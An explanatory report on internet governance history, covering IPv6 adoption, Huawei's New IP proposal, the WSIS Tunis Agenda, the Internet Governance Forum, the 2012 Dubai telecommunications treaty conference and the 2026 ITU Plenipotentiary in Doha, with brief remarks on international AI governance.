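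Companies could also apply a cheaper fix on their own, network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. By late 2024, about 20 billion devices shared about 3 billion IPv4 addresses. The IETF disliked NAT because it interferes with direct communication between devices, and resisted writing a standard for it. But the IETF could not stop companies from using a convenient technology, just as it could not make them adopt an inconvenient one. Companies installed many different versions of NAT, and some software now has to detect which kind it is dealing with.

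IPv6 began to spread after the global pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011. Newer 4G mobile networks could carry both IPv4 and IPv6 at no extra cost, and the share of users with IPv6 rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018. APNIC projected in 2024 that the transition would end in late 2045, although it only extended a straight line through recent data.

Large organisations account for much of the progress. CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* reports that more than half of measured website hosts are now available over IPv6, and that this depends heavily on big hosting and cloud companies. In China the government set targets. Gong's *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, puts the share of Chinese internet users on IPv6 at 77.38% in December 2025, up from 49.11% at the start of the five-year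 plan. That is well above Google's worldwide figure, though the two may count users differently. Even with the government's push, IPv6 carried only about a third of China's traffic.

### New IP

In September 2019 the Chinese equipment maker Huawei took a plan for new internet protocols to the ITU instead of the IETF. NANOG's *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns* lists China Mobile, China Unicom and CAICT, a Chinese government research academy, as supporters. The ITU's standards arm, ITU-T, used *LS/o on New IP, Shaping Future Network* (2019) to send the plan to all its study groups for comment.

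*Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda?* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023; this is Alex Mueller, not Milton Mueller) describes three main features of New IP. It would guarantee limits on delay and loss, for uses such as remote surgery and factory control, whereas today's internet makes a "best effort" to deliver data, with no promise about when or whether it arrives. It would also build security into the network and connect networks that use different kinds of addresses. Nothing in the documents was detailed enough for anyone to implement, and Huawei was asking the ITU to start planning.

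Most of the technical bodies' objections concerned engineering and jurisdiction. In *Response to “New IP, Shaping Future Network” proposal* (2020), the European address registry RIPE NCC called the designs unrealistic and unproven, predicted that adoption would take decades, and insisted that the work belonged at the IETF. The IETF replied on 30 March 2020 that it saw no evidence that the designs were needed. It noted that engineers had been connecting small devices to the internet for over a decade, and that it had published work on satellite links in 1999. It also argued that the speed of light limited the distances over which delays below a millisecond could be guaranteed, and that networks with unrelated addresses would need complex translation, which the proposals themselves had presented as a problem to avoid. The IETF warned that replacing the existing protocols wholesale would create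 "network islands", and asked the ITU not to accept changes to IETF technologies before the IETF had discussed them.

Both organisations were protecting their own roles. But ETNO, the association of European telecom operators, also opposed the plan, saying it was unproven and duplicated existing work. Its members might have lost money by having to replace equipment before it had paid for itself.

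The Financial Times reported in March 2020 that New IP would include tracking features and a "shut up command" for cutting off communications. Milton Mueller called the coverage distorted in the Internet Governance Project's *About that Chinese reinvention of the internet* (2020). He argued that governments would never agree on who should hold a central off switch, and that they already censor and spy using the existing protocols. He also argued that a rival design had little chance of displacing IPv4 soon, since the IETF's own successor, IPv6, had not done so in twenty years. Mueller and Yoo add that China already controls its internet through licensing, state-run chokepoints and real-name registration. They think an economic motive is equally plausible, because new network technology is central to China's industrial policy.

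In July 2020 Huawei renamed the plan "Future Vertical Communications Networks" and presented it as an addition to existing protocols for industries such as manufacturing and energy. Mueller and Yoo think Huawei may have narrowed its aim for pragmatic reasons. In *Internet Evolution Approaches at ITU-T*, a presentation for the Internet Society, Badran (2022) points out that the text of the questions before the ITU had not changed. In December 2020 two ITU study groups declined to take up the work and stopped discussing it until at least March 2022.

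The ITU is a multilateral body, and its own rules were a major reason it turned down the proposal that critics often cite as proof that multilateral control is dangerous. ITU-T normally approves standards and new study questions by consensus, so a single objecting state can usually stop a draft, and bloc voting is of little use. In rare cases a stalled draft can go to ITU-T's assembly for a majority vote, but recent examples have all concerned tariffs and other policy matters.

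ITU approval of New IP could still have mattered. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base mandatory technical requirements on relevant international standards, and ITU standards generally count. An ITU standard would have made it easier for a country to defend imposing New IP at home, though networks elsewhere would still have had no reason to adopt it.

Similar ideas have kept coming back to the ITU. A set of ITU reports on the networks of 2030 had fed into the New IP debate, and the IETF judged them too vague to start writing standards from. In March 2021 an ITU study group nevertheless received proposals that drew on those reports, for "polymorphic" networks with several kinds of addressing and for holographic communications. Badran lists further proposals up to October 2022 and urges vigilance. Some of these, such as a study of more environmentally friendly networks,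 are only loosely connected to New IP.

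## What did the World Summit on the Information Society decide about control of the internet?

The summit did not change who controlled the internet. ICANN continued to manage the root zone under United States supervision. Governments that wanted a change got a discussion forum, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), and a promise of "enhanced cooperation" that nobody had defined. States were still arguing about what that promise meant when they reviewed the summit's results in December 2025.

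The UN held the summit in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Much of the agenda was about getting poorer countries online. The ITU was closely involved, and its secretary-general, Yoshio Utsumi, was also secretary-general of the summit.

### Deadlock in Geneva

Governments at the summit's Geneva meeting could not agree on who should control and manage the internet. According to the United Nations press release *Independent Group Submits Report on Internet Governance* (2005), they asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group to help them decide at the Tunis meeting. The group was to define internet governance, identify the policy issues, work out who should do what, and propose action.

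According to the report of the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005), the group had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society, who took part as individuals and "on an equal footing". Nitin Desai, an adviser to the Secretary-General, chaired it. Its members included officials from Saudi Arabia, Cuba, Iran and Britain, as well as the vice-chairman of ICANN's board, the head of the Latin American address registry and several civil society activists. The group met four times in Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005.

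Their list of priorities began with "Unilateral control by the United States Government" over changes to the root zone. They also noted that the root server operators had no formal relationship with any authority. But much of the list concerned money and access. Internet providers far from the main networks, especially in developing countries, had to pay the full cost of the international circuits that connected them, a cost that a new supervisor for the root zone would not by itself have lowered. IPv4 addresses were unevenly distributed for historical reasons, and many countries struggled to pay to attend the meetings where others made policy.

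The group wrote the definition of internet governance that the Tunis summit later adopted, and agreed that no single government should have a "pre-eminent role". It also recommended a global forum open to everyone, partly because developing countries had nowhere to discuss internet policy as a whole. Bodies such as the OECD, whose members were mostly rich countries, did not admit all of them. The group could not agree on who should oversee the internet, so it offered four models.

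### Four models for oversight

All four models included the forum. The group said oversight could mean auditing, arbitration, policy-setting or regulation, but not day-to-day management that had no effect on public policy.

| Model | Who would decide | Who would only advise or observe | ICANN's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Global Internet Council, anchored in the UN | Governments take the lead | Companies and civil society advise | Answers to the council |
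| 2. No new oversight body | Existing organisations | Governments advise ICANN, perhaps through a stronger GAC | Largely unchanged |
| 3. International Internet Council | Governments take the lead | Companies and civil society advise | The council handles policy issues related to ICANN |
| 4a. Global Internet Policy Council | Governments take the lead | Companies and civil society observe | A committee of the council oversees the new ICANN |
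| 4b. World ICANN, linked to the UN | The private sector takes the lead | Governments and civil society advise or observe, apart from the governments' oversight committee | Reformed and internationalised |
| 4c. Global Internet Governance Forum | Nobody; all groups discuss as equals | Nobody | Not affected |

The Global Internet Council was the most far-reaching proposal. It would have replaced the GAC and taken over the US Commerce Department's role, overseeing additions to and deletions from the root zone, new top-level domains, IP addresses and the reassignment of country codes. It would also have set policy on issues that other intergovernmental bodies did not fully cover, such as spam, privacy and cybercrime, and helped states negotiate treaties. Under this model, a council of governments would have decided Ukraine's 2022 request to remove .ru and the dispute over .amazon, in which Amazon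 could only have advised.

The second model would have changed the least. Its supporters did not say who should do the Commerce Department's job, so the United States would have kept it by default, despite the principle that no government should be pre-eminent. The model could satisfy that principle only if the United States withdrew and no other government took its place. That is roughly what happened in 2016, when American oversight ended and the GAC gained slightly stronger advisory powers.

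The third model resembled the first but had a narrower scope. Its council would have dealt with policy issues "involving national interests", especially those connected with ICANN, and with issues that no existing intergovernmental organisation handled. The model also included a host-country agreement for ICANN, under which the United States would have limited its legal power over the organisation, but ICANN has remained subject to American law.

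The fourth model gave policy, technical management and discussion to separate bodies. It would have demoted civil society, because noncommercial users already had a constituency inside ICANN and would have become observers or advisers there.

Three of the four models would have moved authority from one state to an intergovernmental body. In all three, companies and civil society would have been advisers or observers on public policy. Only the forum would have kept the equal footing that the group's own members had.

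### The bargain in Tunis

A subcommittee under Masood Khan, a Pakistani ambassador, negotiated the internet governance chapter in seven full sessions from 13 to 15 November 2005, just before the summit opened. The World Summit on the Information Society recorded proposals from nine delegations and regional groups on one section alone. Companies and civil society groups made statements at nearly every session.

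The World Summit on the Information Society chose none of the models for oversight. Its Tunis Agenda instead combined statements that supported different approaches. Paragraph 35, which set out each group's role, reserved policy authority for states. But it gave intergovernmental organisations only a "facilitating role" in coordinating public policy, a much smaller role than the first model would have given a UN council.

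Paragraph 55 supported ICANN's defenders. In it, states recognised that existing arrangements "have worked effectively", with the private sector leading day-to-day operations. But in paragraph 68 the same states recognised that all governments "should have an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance". The two statements are hard to reconcile, because one government had a role in the root zone that no other had. The chapter names neither ICANN nor the United States.

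In paragraph 63, states agreed that countries should not be involved in decisions about another country's top-level domain. This protected a government from having its domain deleted at a rival's request. ICANN left .ru in place in 2022 for similar reasons.

The governments that wanted more control also got a promise of "enhanced cooperation" in paragraphs 69 to 71. This was meant to let governments carry out their responsibilities for international internet policy "on an equal footing". It was to include developing global principles for managing critical internet resources, which include the root zone and IP addresses. The UN Secretary-General was supposed to start the process by the end of March 2006, and "relevant organizations" were to start their own and report on it every year.

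The paragraphs don't specify which organisations were relevant, whether governments would get a new body, or what governments could do once they cooperated better. The limits of governments' authority are also unclear. They were to stay out of day-to-day technical matters, but only those that "do not impact on international public policy issues". Deleting a country's domain is a technical operation that removes a few lines from a file, but it is also a public policy issue.

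Governments that wanted multilateral control could read all this as a commitment to build an intergovernmental process whose principles ICANN would have to follow, while those that liked the existing arrangements could read it as a request for ICANN and similar bodies to consult governments more. Both groups could therefore sign without giving up their own reading.

The vagueness favored the existing arrangement, because ICANN was already running the root zone and needed no new agreement to continue, while a new council could not exist until states agreed to create it. Copying the Tunis formula for AI would likely have the same effect. If governments promise to cooperate without saying how, the companies that already build the most capable models, and the states with legal power over those companies, would keep whatever control they have.

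### What Tunis asked of the IGF

Paragraph 72 gave the IGF twelve tasks. Most involve discussing issues, exchanging information, connecting organisations that deal with overlapping problems, and helping people from developing countries take part. One explicitly allows discussion of critical internet resources, so governments could raise the root zone there even though the forum had no power over it. Another lets the forum identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations".

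Under paragraph 77, the IGF would have no oversight function, would not replace existing organisations, would produce nothing binding and would stay out of technical operations. BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the Forum That Could Not Decide* argues that these limits were part of the original design rather than an excuse for a failed institution. That fits the drafting history, since the working group had already kept the forum separate from its oversight models. The limits also made the forum an easy concession for governments that wanted ICANN left alone.

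### The IGF's record

The Internet Governance Forum first met in Athens in 2006 and has met every year since. Anyone can attend for free, in person or online. The next meeting is in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to APC (2026), and participants from more than 165 countries are expected, according to EcoPortal's *El IGF 2026 reunirá a participantes de más de 165 países* (2026). A 40-member advisory group plans the programme. The UN Secretary-General appoints its members from governments, companies, civil society and the technical and academic communities.

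Each meeting of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) produces a chair's summary and, since 2017, a set of "Messages" with the main points. Between meetings, volunteers work on particular subjects. The IGF counted 32 active "dynamic coalitions" in February 2026, on topics such as disability and child safety. Other groups have written up good practice on spam, cybersecurity and the exchange points where networks connect, and a newer group covers AI. The IGF also recognised more than 178 national, regional and youth forums that follow its principles but organise themselves. These forums are probably its most solid achievement, because they let people discuss internet policy with their own officials without travelling to a UN meeting.

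The Internet Governance Forum costs very little to run. Governments, companies, technical organisations and other donors pay for its secretariat through a UN trust fund, and the host country covers most of the cost of the annual meeting. The forum's *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026) shows income of $2.52 million in 2025 and spending of $1.90 million, including $1.17 million on staff. ICANN's draft budget of $142 million was about 75 times that spending. The trust fund had $3.25 million available at the end of the year, enough for about 20 months at the 2025 rate of spending, but it depended on donors who could stop giving.

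A forum can be open to everyone and still not be representative. In April 2026 the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA), which oversees the secretariat, brought experts together in New York to discuss the forum's future. The summary by the Internet Governance Forum (2026) lists travel, interpretation and poor connectivity among the barriers for people from developing countries. The experts also wanted someone to track who speaks at meetings and how often, to encourage new voices, which suggests that the same people had been doing much of the talking.

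Critics of the IGF usually say that it only talks. The forum agrees that it has no power to decide, but says that it "informs and inspires those who do" and has shaped decisions around the world. It names none of those decisions when it describes its impact. The experts in New York, most of them presumably well disposed towards the forum, recommended that it develop measures of its own effectiveness. After twenty years of meetings, the lack of such measures damages its case. It doesn't prove that the forum has had no influence, since an official who picks up an idea in a workshop may use it in a law three years later without citing anyone. But supporters can point to little beyond plausible stories of this kind.

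The IGF could do more without a new mandate, since the Tunis summit allowed it to make recommendations. Its defenders have been wary of negotiated texts, with some reason. If delegates had to agree on wording, governments would send people with instructions, and the open argument that makes the forum useful would probably suffer. Most reformers have therefore looked for ways to make its discussions more useful. In 2019 a UN panel proposed an "IGF Plus" with a policy incubator and a help desk, and in 2022 the Secretary-General added a Leadership Panel to carry the forum's ideas to people with power to act on them. The experts in New York suggested a one-year trial of small "policy labs" that would produce short papers on emerging problems. Concettina Cassa and Anriette Esterhuysen, in CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF*, want more timely results and closer links to policymakers while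 keeping the forum free of negotiation.

Some defenders make the larger claim that the IGF moved disputes about control out of treaty talks, which is only partly true. In 2005 the forum gave unhappy governments a place to raise their complaints about the root zone, and the summit ended without a new intergovernmental council. But governments took the disputes to the ITU's treaty conference in Dubai in 2012 and kept returning to them in the UN General Assembly. The forum may have eased tensions in between, though nobody can tell how governments would have behaved without it. The slow progress of enhanced cooperation is evidence against the full claim, because the governments that most wanted it never accepted the IGF as an answer.

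### Enhanced cooperation, twenty years on

Ten years after Tunis, states still disagreed about what they had promised there. In December 2015 the UN General Assembly asked for a working group, under the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development, to recommend how to carry out enhanced cooperation. In 2025 the Assembly recalled the group's work in paragraph 92 but endorsed no recommendation from it. In paragraph 91 it reaffirmed that internet governance should follow the Geneva and Tunis texts, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation", a phrase that still had no definition.

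The 2025 negotiations nearly broke down. According to Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, negotiators put the third draft through a silence procedure, in which a text passes if no state objects by a set time. The objections reopened several dozen paragraphs. A fourth version failed the same way a few days before the deadline, and the President of the General Assembly had to step in.

UN DESA published draft amendments from the talks, including one that would have reaffirmed the "sovereign right of States to determine their national rules for Internet usage". The final preamble has no such clause. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/173 without a vote on 17 December 2025, though some accounts, including the IGF's, give 16 December, the first day of the two-day meeting.

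The clearest decision was in paragraph 99, which made the IGF a permanent UN forum with a secretariat at DESA. Until then the forum had operated under temporary mandates, which the Assembly renewed in 2010 and 2015. According to the UN account of the debate, the European Union told the Assembly that it had long wanted the forum to be permanent. The forum must now report every year on its efforts to improve, and states asked UN agencies to take its results into account. States will review the whole arrangement again in 2035.

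Paragraph 101 was a compromise over the role of governments at the IGF. Some states had wanted a separate governmental segment, which some of them saw as a way to finally deliver enhanced cooperation. Others feared that it would weaken the forum's multistakeholder character, although CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* points out that members of parliament already had their own track. The final text asks the forum to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders".

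Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), a transcript of the final meeting, shows that few of the states that spoke were fully satisfied. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, and regretted that the language on dialogue among governments had been weakened. Iran complained that the resolution treated the IGF as "a substitute rather than a complement" and left enhanced cooperation undefined and unimplemented. That is a fair description of the text. India welcomed the permanent forum but insisted on the primary role of states in global decision-making.

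The United States raised the opposite objection. It supported the multistakeholder model but had "serious reservations" about anything that "legitimizes international governance of the Internet", and it dissociated itself from language that conflicted with its positions. It also wanted the multistakeholder model to preserve sovereignty, a word the model's opponents have used more often. Argentina also rejected governance that limits sovereignty.

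Many of the other reservations had little to do with who controls the internet. Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nigeria objected to, or reserved the right to interpret, passages on sexual violence and reproductive health. Russia distanced itself from paragraphs on "information integrity" and from a larger role for the UN's human rights office. The United States and Ukraine defended economic sanctions, while the Group of 77 thought the text didn't criticize sanctions strongly enough. These states could let the resolution pass because it was not binding and each could record its own interpretation.

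Making the IGF permanent did not settle its finances either. The UN's secretariat told the Assembly that carrying out the decisions on the forum would require an initial $1.43 million, including funding for six posts, and that it could do so only if the UN had enough cash. The experts who met in New York expected the regular UN budget to cover only part of the forum's needs, with donors still paying for most of its staff, premises and activities.

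The same experts suggested adapting existing sessions for the dialogue among governments, such as the high-level meetings and the ministerial events on the day before the forum opens, rather than creating a new track. Governments would help set the agenda, and other groups would take part in the planning. If the IGF follows this advice, the states that have been asking since 2005 for a place to make internet policy among themselves will get a better-organised session, but they will still be unable to make policy there because the IGF has no power to do so.

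## What happened at the 2012 ITU treaty conference?

The governments that left Tunis without an intergovernmental council for the internet got another chance in December 2012, when the ITU's member states met in Dubai for the World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12). They were there to revise a telephone treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), which meant they could write binding rules rather than only talk, as they did at the IGF. Eventually 89 states signed the new version and 55 did not, even though its text never mentioned the internet.

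### A treaty about telephone calls

States wrote the ITRs in 1988 by merging separate treaties on telegraphs and telephones. Government-owned monopolies still carried most international calls, and the treaty covered how they connected their networks and paid one another. The country where a call began paid the country where it ended, at a rate the two had agreed on, according to Pepper and Sharp's detailed account of the Dubai conference. Both worked for Cisco, which makes internet equipment and had an interest in keeping the internet out of telephone regulation.

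Poorer countries valued this because it earned them money. Suppose people in a rich country make 10 million minutes of calls a year to a poor one, and people in the poor country make 2 million minutes of calls back. If each side pays the other 50 cents a minute, the poor country's telephone company receives $4 million more than it pays out, in foreign currency, even though completing a call may cost it only 10 cents a minute. Real rates were often well above cost, and rich countries tended to make more calls to poor ones than they received from them, so the system worked as a subsidy.

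The subsidy shrank after the US Federal Communications Commission opted out of the payment system in 1997 and many other countries followed. It also shrank because people began to make calls over the internet and carriers found cheaper ways to route the rest. States that had lost this income had good reason to reopen the treaty, especially if new rules might make online services pay the networks that carried their traffic.

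The 1988 treaty had also allowed carriers to make "special arrangements" outside its rules. This exception was the treaty's main contribution to the internet, because the physical links of the international internet developed under it.

### What states proposed

Almost 1,600 delegates from 151 states came to Dubai, and member states submitted 1,275 proposals, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. Hamadoun Touré, the ITU's secretary-general, had declared that the conference was not about the internet. But its rules obliged it to consider whatever members sent in, and several of them sent in proposals about the internet:

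- Some wanted to define the word "Internet" in the treaty and give each state the right to regulate its "national segment". At the end of the first week, Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Bahrain, Iraq, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates announced a draft under which states would have the right to manage the internet, including its names and addresses.
- Sudan and Cuba wanted states to have a right of access to websites.
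- Some African states insisted on a provision against spam, which they said used up much of their international bandwidth.
- Other proposals dealt with cybersecurity, the routes that traffic takes between countries and the exchange points where networks meet. Some would have let network operators charge online services for better delivery.

The United States didn't want to discuss any of this. Terry Kramer, the head of its delegation, said the delegation had not expected "a discussion on the internet" when it came to Dubai (Ermert, 2012, *WCIT Split After Split “Vote” On Internet Governance Resolution*).

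### The last days in Dubai

The United States, Britain and others persuaded the conference to drop every mention of the internet from the treaty. The conference instead put the wording in Resolution 3, a non-binding text that Russia had proposed.

The conference took up the resolution late on Wednesday 12 December. At about 1:30 the next morning, the chairman, Mohamed Al-Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked for a "sense of the room". Delegates held up their name plates, and he declared that a majority had adopted the resolution. New Zealand, Sweden and Spain objected. The ITU normally decides by consensus, and Touré had said it would do so in Dubai. Al-Ghanim used the show of name plates to end the argument, though it can be a reasonable way to find out how divided a room is, much like a hum at the IETF. His own country's support for the draft on managing the internet made matters worse.

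On Thursday afternoon delegates still disagreed about which companies the treaty should cover and about the provisions on security and bulk messages. An official from Slovenia's telecoms regulator said the conference needed a "miracle". States then compromised, accepting the two provisions once the treaty included a new term for the companies it covered and a statement that it did not deal with the content of communications.

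The final dispute was about sanctions. The draft preamble committed states to carrying out the treaty in line with their human rights obligations. On Thursday night some states asked to add a right for all member states to access international telecommunication services. The idea came from the Sudanese and Cuban proposal on websites. It was aimed at American sanctions on Cuba and at the measures the United States and Europe had taken after the UN imposed sanctions on Sudan over Darfur. Opponents replied that human rights belong to individuals and not to states. Al-Ghanim and Touré both tried several times to talk the sponsors out of it.

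Iran then raised a point of order and called for a vote, the only official one of the conference. The new clause passed by a majority, though neither the ITU's summary nor Pepper and Sharp's account gives the count. Al-Ghanim declared the treaty approved. The United States immediately announced that it would not sign, and Britain, Sweden and others said the same.

Of the 151 states that attended, 144 were eligible to sign the treaty, and 89 did so on 14 December, including Russia, China, Brazil and the Arab states. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, Britain and most of Europe, but also less wealthy countries, including Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. Any of them could still join later.

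### Did the UN try to take over the internet?

Many people remember the Dubai conference as a UN attempt to take over the internet. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, was already calling Resolution 3 an "Internet power grab" the morning after the chairman declared it adopted.

Eight governments wanted the treaty of the ITU, a UN agency, to recognise a right of states to manage internet names and addresses. Member states can adopt a treaty text even if every company and engineer present objects. But the demand came from those governments, not from the ITU's own officials, who have no vote. The governments sought power for states, each over its own part of the network, more than for the ITU. Had the proposal passed, ICANN would still have held the root zone under its contract with the US government, which was refusing to sign. The proposal would have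 given its sponsors a legal text to cite at home and in later negotiations, which was a real danger, but a smaller one than ICANN losing the root zone.

The sponsors got little of this in the end, as a comparison of the proposals with the adopted text makes clear.

| What states proposed | What the conference adopted | What still worried critics |
|---|---|---|
| A right for states to manage the internet, including names and addresses | Nothing in the treaty; a non-binding resolution | A bigger ITU role in internet policy |
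| Rules on cybersecurity and information security | A promise to try to keep networks secure and robust | More security talks among governments only |
| Rules against spam | Encouragement to limit "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" | An excuse for governments to filter email |
| A treaty that covers more kinds of company | Coverage of "authorized operating agencies", which a state authorises or recognises to serve the public | A broad reading of the new term |
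| A right for states to know which routes their traffic takes | Operators agree on routes between themselves | Very little, since operators already did this |
| Charges on online services for better delivery | No such rule; a resolution that sends billing and payment disputes to an ITU study group | Vague wording that might reach online services |
| Telephone numbering rules extended to internet names and addresses | Rules on caller identification and misuse of telephone numbers | Restrictions on internet calls |

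Pepper and Sharp, two Cisco employees, list most of these worries themselves but also say the treaty had some important positive results for the internet. It kept the exception for special arrangements and recognised commercial agreements between carriers as an alternative to the old payment system. Their view is a useful check on the alarm in the rest of their industry.

Critics had better grounds for concern about Resolution 3. It instructs the secretary-general to help the ITU play an "active and constructive role" in the multistakeholder model, as described in paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda. That paragraph reserves policy authority for states. Several countries asked for an additional reference to paragraph 55, in which states had recognised that the existing arrangements worked, but the final text omits it. Russia also attached a declaration to its signature that called the internet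 a new global telecommunication infrastructure and reserved the right to make public policy for it, including at the international level. Russia could therefore still claim that the treaty's rules on telecommunications applied to the internet, regardless of what the other states thought they had agreed.

### What split the conference

Pepper and Sharp think the access clause divided the conference more than any other disagreement. It arrived on the second-to-last night, nobody could say exactly whose services a state would have a right to, and delegates had no time to consult their governments. They believe many countries that might have signed decided not to because of it. This view doesn't obviously serve Cisco, which would have gained more from blaming the proposals about the internet. Ermert also reports that the vote ended any chance of wide agreement.

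Her reporting also suggests a limit to this explanation. On 12 December, a day before the vote, the United States and European countries had set out their red lines, and they saw even the slightest implication for the internet as a reason not to sign. The treaty still contained provisions on security and bulk messages, and Resolution 3 accompanied it. The United States might well have refused to sign even if the access clause had been left out. The clause better explains why so many other countries also refused.

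### The case for signing

Touré pointed out that a clear majority of states had signed, and that they represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those without a connection. He said 4.5 billion people were offline, including 700 million out of reach of any mobile network. He was defending his own conference, but many signatories did have practical problems that the internet's private institutions had done little to solve.

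The new treaty commits states to create favourable conditions for regional traffic exchange points, with the aim of lowering costs and improving connections. Without an exchange point nearby, even a message between neighbouring countries may have to use the expensive international circuits that the UN working group had listed among its concerns in 2005. Some engineers feared that governments would use the commitment as a pretext for regulation, but it was probably the most useful article in the treaty for countries paying for those circuits.

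The conference also agreed on measures that did not threaten ICANN or the IETF. The treaty included provisions to make mobile roaming charges more transparent, improve access for people with disabilities and reduce electronic waste. A separate resolution was meant to help landlocked countries and small islands reach international fibre-optic cables.

Even the two most criticised provisions, on spam and on access to international networks, addressed real grievances. Spam costs more where bandwidth is scarce and expensive. Pepper and Sharp respond that many of the delegates who wanted the spam provision did not know the standard techniques for blocking spam, or whether networks in their own countries used them. If that is right, training would have helped more than a treaty, but the grievance was still real. A government under sanctions could also reasonably object to a few powerful states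 deciding who may use international networks. But the clause gave the right of access to governments, not citizens, so it would not have helped people whose own government cut them off.

Signing the treaty could not bring back lost telephone revenue. The draft had included detailed rules on payments, which one country argued would distort the market. The conference moved them to a resolution that invites states to cooperate on disputes and asks an ITU study group to look into billing and fraud.

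### One treaty in two versions

The 2012 treaty took effect on 1 January 2015, but the 1988 version also remains in force. The ITU has since convened three expert groups to review the treaty, in 2017–2018, 2019–2022 and 2023–2026. All three were open to states and to the companies and other organisations that belong to the ITU's sectors. The last group held six meetings but could not agree on what to do next, according to the ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026).

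Its members disagreed about whether having two versions was a problem. Some said the Vienna Convention, the general law on treaties, already settles which version applies in a given case. Others said the split made the treaty less useful and harmed the ITU's image, and they wanted one text for everybody.

They also disagreed about whether anyone still uses the 1988 telephone treaty. One regional survey of operators found no examples, and no case in which the existence of two versions had disrupted business. Another found operators that cite the treaty in their commercial contracts. Both results can be true, since the surveys covered different regions. Other members argued that most operators rely on the treaty without mentioning it, because it allows them to avoid its old payment system. If so, that permission is the part of the treaty that matters most today.

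The final report lists four possible ways forward: drop the discussion, suspend it until states agree on how to proceed, set up another expert group, or call a new treaty conference to revise or abolish the rules. The RCC, the regional body of post-Soviet states, left the choice to the ITU's next Plenipotentiary Conference, but made clear in a statement attached to the ITU report that it wanted a new treaty conference. It suggested that the host of the ITU's 2028 standards assembly could invite states to one.

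The RCC argues that some countries block work on the ITRs while negotiating technology treaties in regional groups that poorer countries cannot join. It reads the law as allowing the states that want to revise the treaty to do so among themselves, while the others keep the 1988 text. This would bind no state without its consent, but it would add a third version to a treaty meant to give all countries the same rules.

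The expert group also discussed AI. Some members listed it among the new issues that a revised treaty should cover, while others thought a treaty was too inflexible for any fast-moving technology. A participant named Hill drafted specific rules for AI in international telecommunication networks. Under these rules, states would hold the builders of such systems accountable for what they produce, keep AI from having full autonomous control of critical systems, and try to ensure that developers disclose training data and model designs. In January 2026, Hill also submitted the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI. According to the ITU record of the meeting, some members objected that it had nothing to do with the ITRs, and the group simply noted it. The group could not agree on whether to revise the ITRs, so work on an AI treaty was unlikely to begin there.

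### Doha, November 2026

The Plenipotentiary Conference is the ITU's highest decision-making body and meets every four years to elect its leaders, set its budget and revise its resolutions. It met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) explains that only states could vote. Companies, engineers and civil society groups attended as observers with few chances to speak.

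Two days before the ITU's Doha meeting opened, a group of African countries submitted an amendment to Resolution 146, which governs how the ITU reviews the ITRs, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Some proposals would have reopened treaty negotiations, while others would have ended the reviews. The Internet Society opposed a new treaty conference, which it thought could repeat the split of 2012 and lead to binding rules on matters that technical bodies handle better. States had also submitted proposals on the ITU's role in internet addresses, DNS security and payments between networks.

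CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported on 28 November that the ITU's closing announcement did not explain how the conference had resolved the proposals on Resolution 146 or the internet. The provisional Final Acts, which contain the decisions, were available only to authorised ITU users. The day after states decided, people outside the ITU could not find out whether they had voted for another treaty conference like the one in Dubai. By contrast, anyone can read why the IETF rejected a draft on a public mailing list.

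The conference did publish its broad priorities. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, lists them:

- On AI, states agreed to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards and help developing countries build skills.
- On the internet and other networks, they agreed to make submarine cables, land networks and satellites more resilient and to make connections more affordable.
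- They also agreed on work to protect children online, prepare communications for disasters, reduce the climate impact of telecommunications, develop "smart" cities and villages, and support lunar missions with radio spectrum.

Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes the result as expanding the ITU's work on AI. The published priorities cover standards, security and training, and none gives the ITU power over the companies that build AI models.

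The United States had tried to rule out a wider role for the ITU. In 2022 it had helped propose the ITU's first general resolution on AI, Resolution 214. Four years later it asked the conference to replace "artificial intelligence" in that resolution with "super intelligence", remove references to shared concerns and bar the ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion article by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, criticised the plan a week before the conference. It described the five other proposals on the resolution as modest. They came from the African and European regional groups, the Arab states, Australia, and China, India and Vietnam jointly. The announced priorities are consistent with either a resolution limited to standards and skills or one that also left room for work on governance.

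Of the 179 states that took part in Doha, 158 signed the Final Acts, a much higher share than in Dubai. But signing meant something different in Dubai, where states were signing a revised treaty. The Doha conference mostly dealt with resolutions that guide the ITU's own work, and the Internet Society had expected no changes to the ITU's founding treaties.

The elections went well for the United States and its allies. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, ran unopposed for a second term as secretary-general. Nele Leosk of Estonia defeated the incumbent head of the development bureau, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, which left no African in the top leadership. Bahrain's Adel Darwish became deputy secretary-general, Seizo Onoe of Japan took the standards post, and Eric Fournier of France took the radio post. The United States and China both won seats on the ITU Council and the Radio Regulations Board,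 while Russia won a seat on neither.

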